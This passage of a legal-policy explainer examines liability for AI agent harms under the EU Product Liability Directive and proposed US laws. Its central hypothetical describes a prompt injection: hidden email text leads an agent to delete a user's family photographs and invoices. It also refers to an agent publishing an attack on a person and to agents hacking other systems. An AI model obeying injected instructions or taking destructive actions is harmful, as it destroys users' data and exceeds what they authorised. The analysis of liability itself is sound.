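| Corrupts a laptop so badly that it never starts again | Yes, unless she uses it only for work |
| Forwards bank emails to a stranger | No, though data protection law may help |
| Pays a fake invoice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Publishes an attack on someone, as in the Matplotlib incident | Only if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

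The directive covers a laptop that its owner uses for both work and family, but not a folder of files used for both. If nobody can recover lost photographs, their value is hard to establish, and each country decides whether to compensate the owner for distress.

The directive's exclusion of financial losses matters most for agents that shop or pay bills. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive wouldn't change that.

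### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people might foreseeably use the product, how the seller presents it, what it connects to and whether it can learn. A security flaw can be a defect. Warnings don't make a dangerous product safe, so a company selling an agent could not avoid liability by publishing a trust model like OpenClaw's.

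A seller could argue that the public can't expect an agent to be completely safe from prompt injection, since nobody knows how to prevent it completely. The claimant would probably do better to criticise the harness than the model, because ordinary code can prevent an agent from deleting thousands of files without asking, and the seller chose not to write that code.

Courts will presume a defect in three situations:

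- the company doesn't hand over relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The rule on mandatory safety requirements will become more useful in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act starts requiring secure default settings. A paid agent whose sandbox is off by default might then count as defective until its maker proves otherwise.

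If the complexity of the technology still makes a case too hard to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can contest all of this, but a start-up that kept no logs or test results would struggle to do so.

### The defences

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market. This defence might help a company in Cline's position, because someone published the hijacked release without its permission. It would be harder to argue in a case like xz, where the attacker was entitled to publish.

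A manufacturer can also argue that the defect probably arose after the sale, but the directive largely removes this defence for software. As long as the company can supply updates, it is liable for harm caused by faulty updates or missing security fixes.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific knowledge of the time. It should be of little use to developers in claims over prompt injection, because that vulnerability is well known, and a defect can be discoverable even if nobody can fully fix it.

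The company owes the full amount even when an attacker also caused the damage. It may owe less if the customer was careless, for example by ignoring an update. A customer who waits three days before installing new versions, as PyPI recommends, can argue that the delay was a precaution, but that argument would not help someone still running last year's version.

### Late laws and old products

A directive generally binds private companies only after each country has written it into national law, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Austria had no government bill in parliament five days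 before the deadline, according to Januschewsky. In countries without the new law, victims may have to rely on older national rules, under which the status of software is less certain.

The rules also apply only to products put on the market after 8 December. An agent first sold in November stays under the old law until an update changes it substantially, for example by letting an email reader run commands. Courts may have trouble deciding when a substantial change occurred in projects that release a new version every two days.

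### One deletion, three developers

Suppose a woman in a country that has adopted the new law uses an agent to manage her email. A stranger sends a message with hidden text telling the agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes ten years of family photographs and a folder of client invoices. She has no backup. A recovery firm charges €900 to restore the photographs and €400 to restore the invoices. The police can't find the sender.

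If a hobbyist published the agent for free with a donation link, a person harmed by it has no claim against him under the directive, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The injured person could still sue him for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place, but would have to prove that he was careless, and he might be unable to pay.

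She might also sue the company whose model the agent used, since the directive treats software accessed over the internet as a product. The company would reply that the model only suggested the deletion, and that the hobbyist's harness carried it out without asking her. No court has ruled on that argument under the new law. If she ran an openly released model on her own laptop, she may not have even this company to sue.

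If a start-up sold her the agent, she has a good claim for the €900. The start-up can't rely on its terms of service, because no contract can exclude liability to the injured person. She must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. She gets nothing under the directive for the invoices.

She may still not get paid. If the same email reached 5,000 customers with similar losses, the three-person start-up would owe €4.5 million and go bankrupt long before paying it all. Countries may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but the directive doesn't require them to.

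When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's official representative in the EU. Someone who downloads an agent directly from an American start-up's website may find that neither exists.

The large firm is the easiest defendant. If it built the hobbyist's free agent into its office software, it is liable for the whole product, including the part it didn't write. The claimant still can't sue the hobbyist under the directive. She could try to sue him for negligence, but has little reason to when she can claim from a company that can probably pay.

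If the firm used the start-up's paid agent instead, she could sue either company for the full amount. The firm could then try to recover what it paid from the start-up. The directive lets the two companies agree in advance that the firm won't do this, provided the start-up was a small enterprise, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and turnover or assets below a set limit. This is a good clause for a start-up to ask for, though a large customer can refuse it. Even with the clause, the victim could still sue the start-up directly. The start-up would have a defence if the defect came from the firm's own design, for instance because the firm had removed an approval step.

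Skills complicate all three versions because a company may be responsible for an add-on that it presents as part of its product. Merely letting users install an add-on or recommending a brand doesn't make the company responsible. A start-up that advertises "5,000 built-in skills" would therefore take on more risk than one that lets users find their own.

### The law the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault caused harm from an AI system. It could have helped people recover some of the losses that the product rules exclude. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

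Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want AI liability rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared a harmful AI product to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act does little for the woman in the example, because it mainly regulates developers and wouldn't compensate her for her photographs.

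### The United States: "as is" and negligence

American developers can avoid more of this liability by contract. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, a seller can exclude the unwritten promise that goods are fit for ordinary use by selling them "as is". The MIT licence uses the same words. Some states restrict such clauses for consumer goods, and it is unclear how far the Code applies to software that developers give away.

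An explicit promise is harder to disclaim. If a company says that the agent it sells always runs in a sandbox, and it doesn't, the customer may have a claim for breach of that promise. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, could also be a basis for holding AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Both possibilities give developers who sell agents a reason to describe the default settings correctly.

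A victim can also sue for negligence, but must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it. Courts often reject such claims when the loss is only financial, and they differ on whether deleted data counts as property. State product liability law can impose liability without fault, though courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product.

The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, with a safe harbour for companies that develop software securely. The law would hold companies that sell finished products responsible, not the open-source developers of components inside them. Congress has not passed such a law.

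### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have since proposed several AI liability laws, some of which could apply to hobbyists. None had taken effect by early December 2026.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Bexis (2025) lists four grounds for suing: careless design, failure to warn, a broken explicit promise, and a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. The bill defines an AI system broadly enough to include a free email agent, judging by Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A company that deploys someone else's system could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer is a volunteer with no money, the company would presumably have to stay in the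 case, which is better for the victim.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy also introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators liable, under civil and criminal law, for agents that hack other systems (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's plan covered reckless design by makers and reckless deployment by users. A careful volunteer has less to fear from a recklessness test than from strict liability, which applies even to careful developers.

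*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers over harm by agents. This might help someone like Shambaugh, who never chose to use the agent that attacked him. Other drafts would create a general duty of care. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) describes one that would apply to deployers as well as developers.

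President Trump and many Republicans want to hold back on regulation so that the US can compete with China. In September the White House preferred commitments that AI executives signed and that Trump called "morally binding", but users can't sue over them. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. They are preparing bills that include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), but Trump could veto them.

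### Who should pay?

Any rule for small developers has to take into account that they can't pay large damages awards and can stop publishing whenever the risk seems too high.

Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. When the developer is a large company, this helps the victim, who doesn't have to find out what went wrong inside it. When the developer is a hobbyist, the victim would win a judgment she couldn't collect, and the case might cost the hobbyist his savings and discourage other hobbyists.

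The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, avoids this in a model bill on strict liability. Only developers of the most advanced models would be liable, and only for catastrophic harm. The bill exempts deployers, integrators and providers of tools, so it shouldn't apply to a harness author. It also wouldn't help someone who has lost her photographs, because that harm isn't catastrophic. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers ordinary product liability and allows courts to hold several parties in a model's supply chain liable for the same harm. Depending on the wording of the exceptions, that chain could include a small agent developer.

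A safe harbour protects developers from liability if they can show that they followed a recognised standard. In a statement to the US Senate about protecting AI models from theft, the legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold suggested either creating a safe harbour or limiting strict liability to the largest developers. The same options exist for agents. A safe harbour is attractive to a volunteer if the standard requires things like a sandbox that is on by default, approval before deletion and a working address for security reports. Requiring a second reviewer for every change or thousands of test runs on each new model would make it useless to them.

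Nobody has yet written a suitable standard. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards institute NIST produce guidelines for securing agents. A later law could refer to those guidelines. Under a safe harbour, though, a victim whose files were deleted by an agent gets no compensation if the developer met the standard.

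Making only sellers and deployers liable, as the 2023 strategy proposed, accounts for both facts better. These companies can raise prices or buy insurance, and they decide whether a free component is good enough to use. The EU directive comes close to this. The approach has a weakness, because many people install free agents directly, with no company in between, as most early OpenClaw users did. Liability for sellers could also discourage a hobbyist from charging €3 a month, even if the income would pay for better security.

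Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has argued for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. Most countries already require this of drivers, because many of them couldn't pay for a serious accident. The case is strong for a start-up selling agents. But any premium is more than a hobbyist's project earns, so compulsory insurance would in effect be a fee for publishing free software. Many hobbyists would not pay it, and some might publish anonymously instead.

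The Linux Foundation and other open-source groups wanted the EU's rules to exempt volunteers entirely. ITPro's *"Ill-informed" EU lawmakers risk blurring the definition of open source* reports that, while lawmakers were debating the Cyber Resilience Act, these groups warned that liability could have a "chilling effect". An exemption keeps volunteers publishing, and victims lose little because most volunteers couldn't have paid them anyway. But it removes any legal pressure on a careless developer whose free agent has a million users.

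The most sensible combination is probably liability for sellers, compulsory insurance for sellers with more than a few thousand customers, and a compensation fund for people harmed by agents that are given away free. The directive permits such funds when nobody is liable. AI companies could pay a small levy on the model access that agents use, which would raise money roughly in proportion to agent use. The fund would need to set a low limit on each claim and require evidence such as logs, or it would attract false claims.

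### What nobody has measured

There is little direct evidence that liability makes software safer, since software makers have mostly avoided it. Studies of other products have reached different conclusions. In 1994 the United States barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents then became less common, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Agent users might also be more careful if they knew they couldn't sue, but a pilot understands the danger much better than someone who has just installed an email assistant.

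Some indirect evidence supports the fear that developers will stop publishing. In the early 1990s, American companies that supplied plastics for medical implants faced lawsuits over implants they hadn't made. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in implants fell sharply afterwards. The suppliers earned little from implants, so the business wasn't worth the legal risk. A volunteer earns nothing from a company that uses her code, so she has even less reason to accept legal risk. Still, open-source developers have motives that plastics companies don't, and no study shows how many would stop.

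Insurance is the biggest unknown. Insurers prefer losses that happen independently, like house fires in different cities, but a single malicious email can harm every customer of an agent in the same week. Changing the underlying model can also change the risk suddenly, and insurers have no long record of claims for setting prices. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover lost data and software defects, which suggests that some don't.

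By 9 December 2030, the Commission has to report on the availability of product liability insurance. A start-up that sells its first agent this month will need to ask a broker about cover before then.
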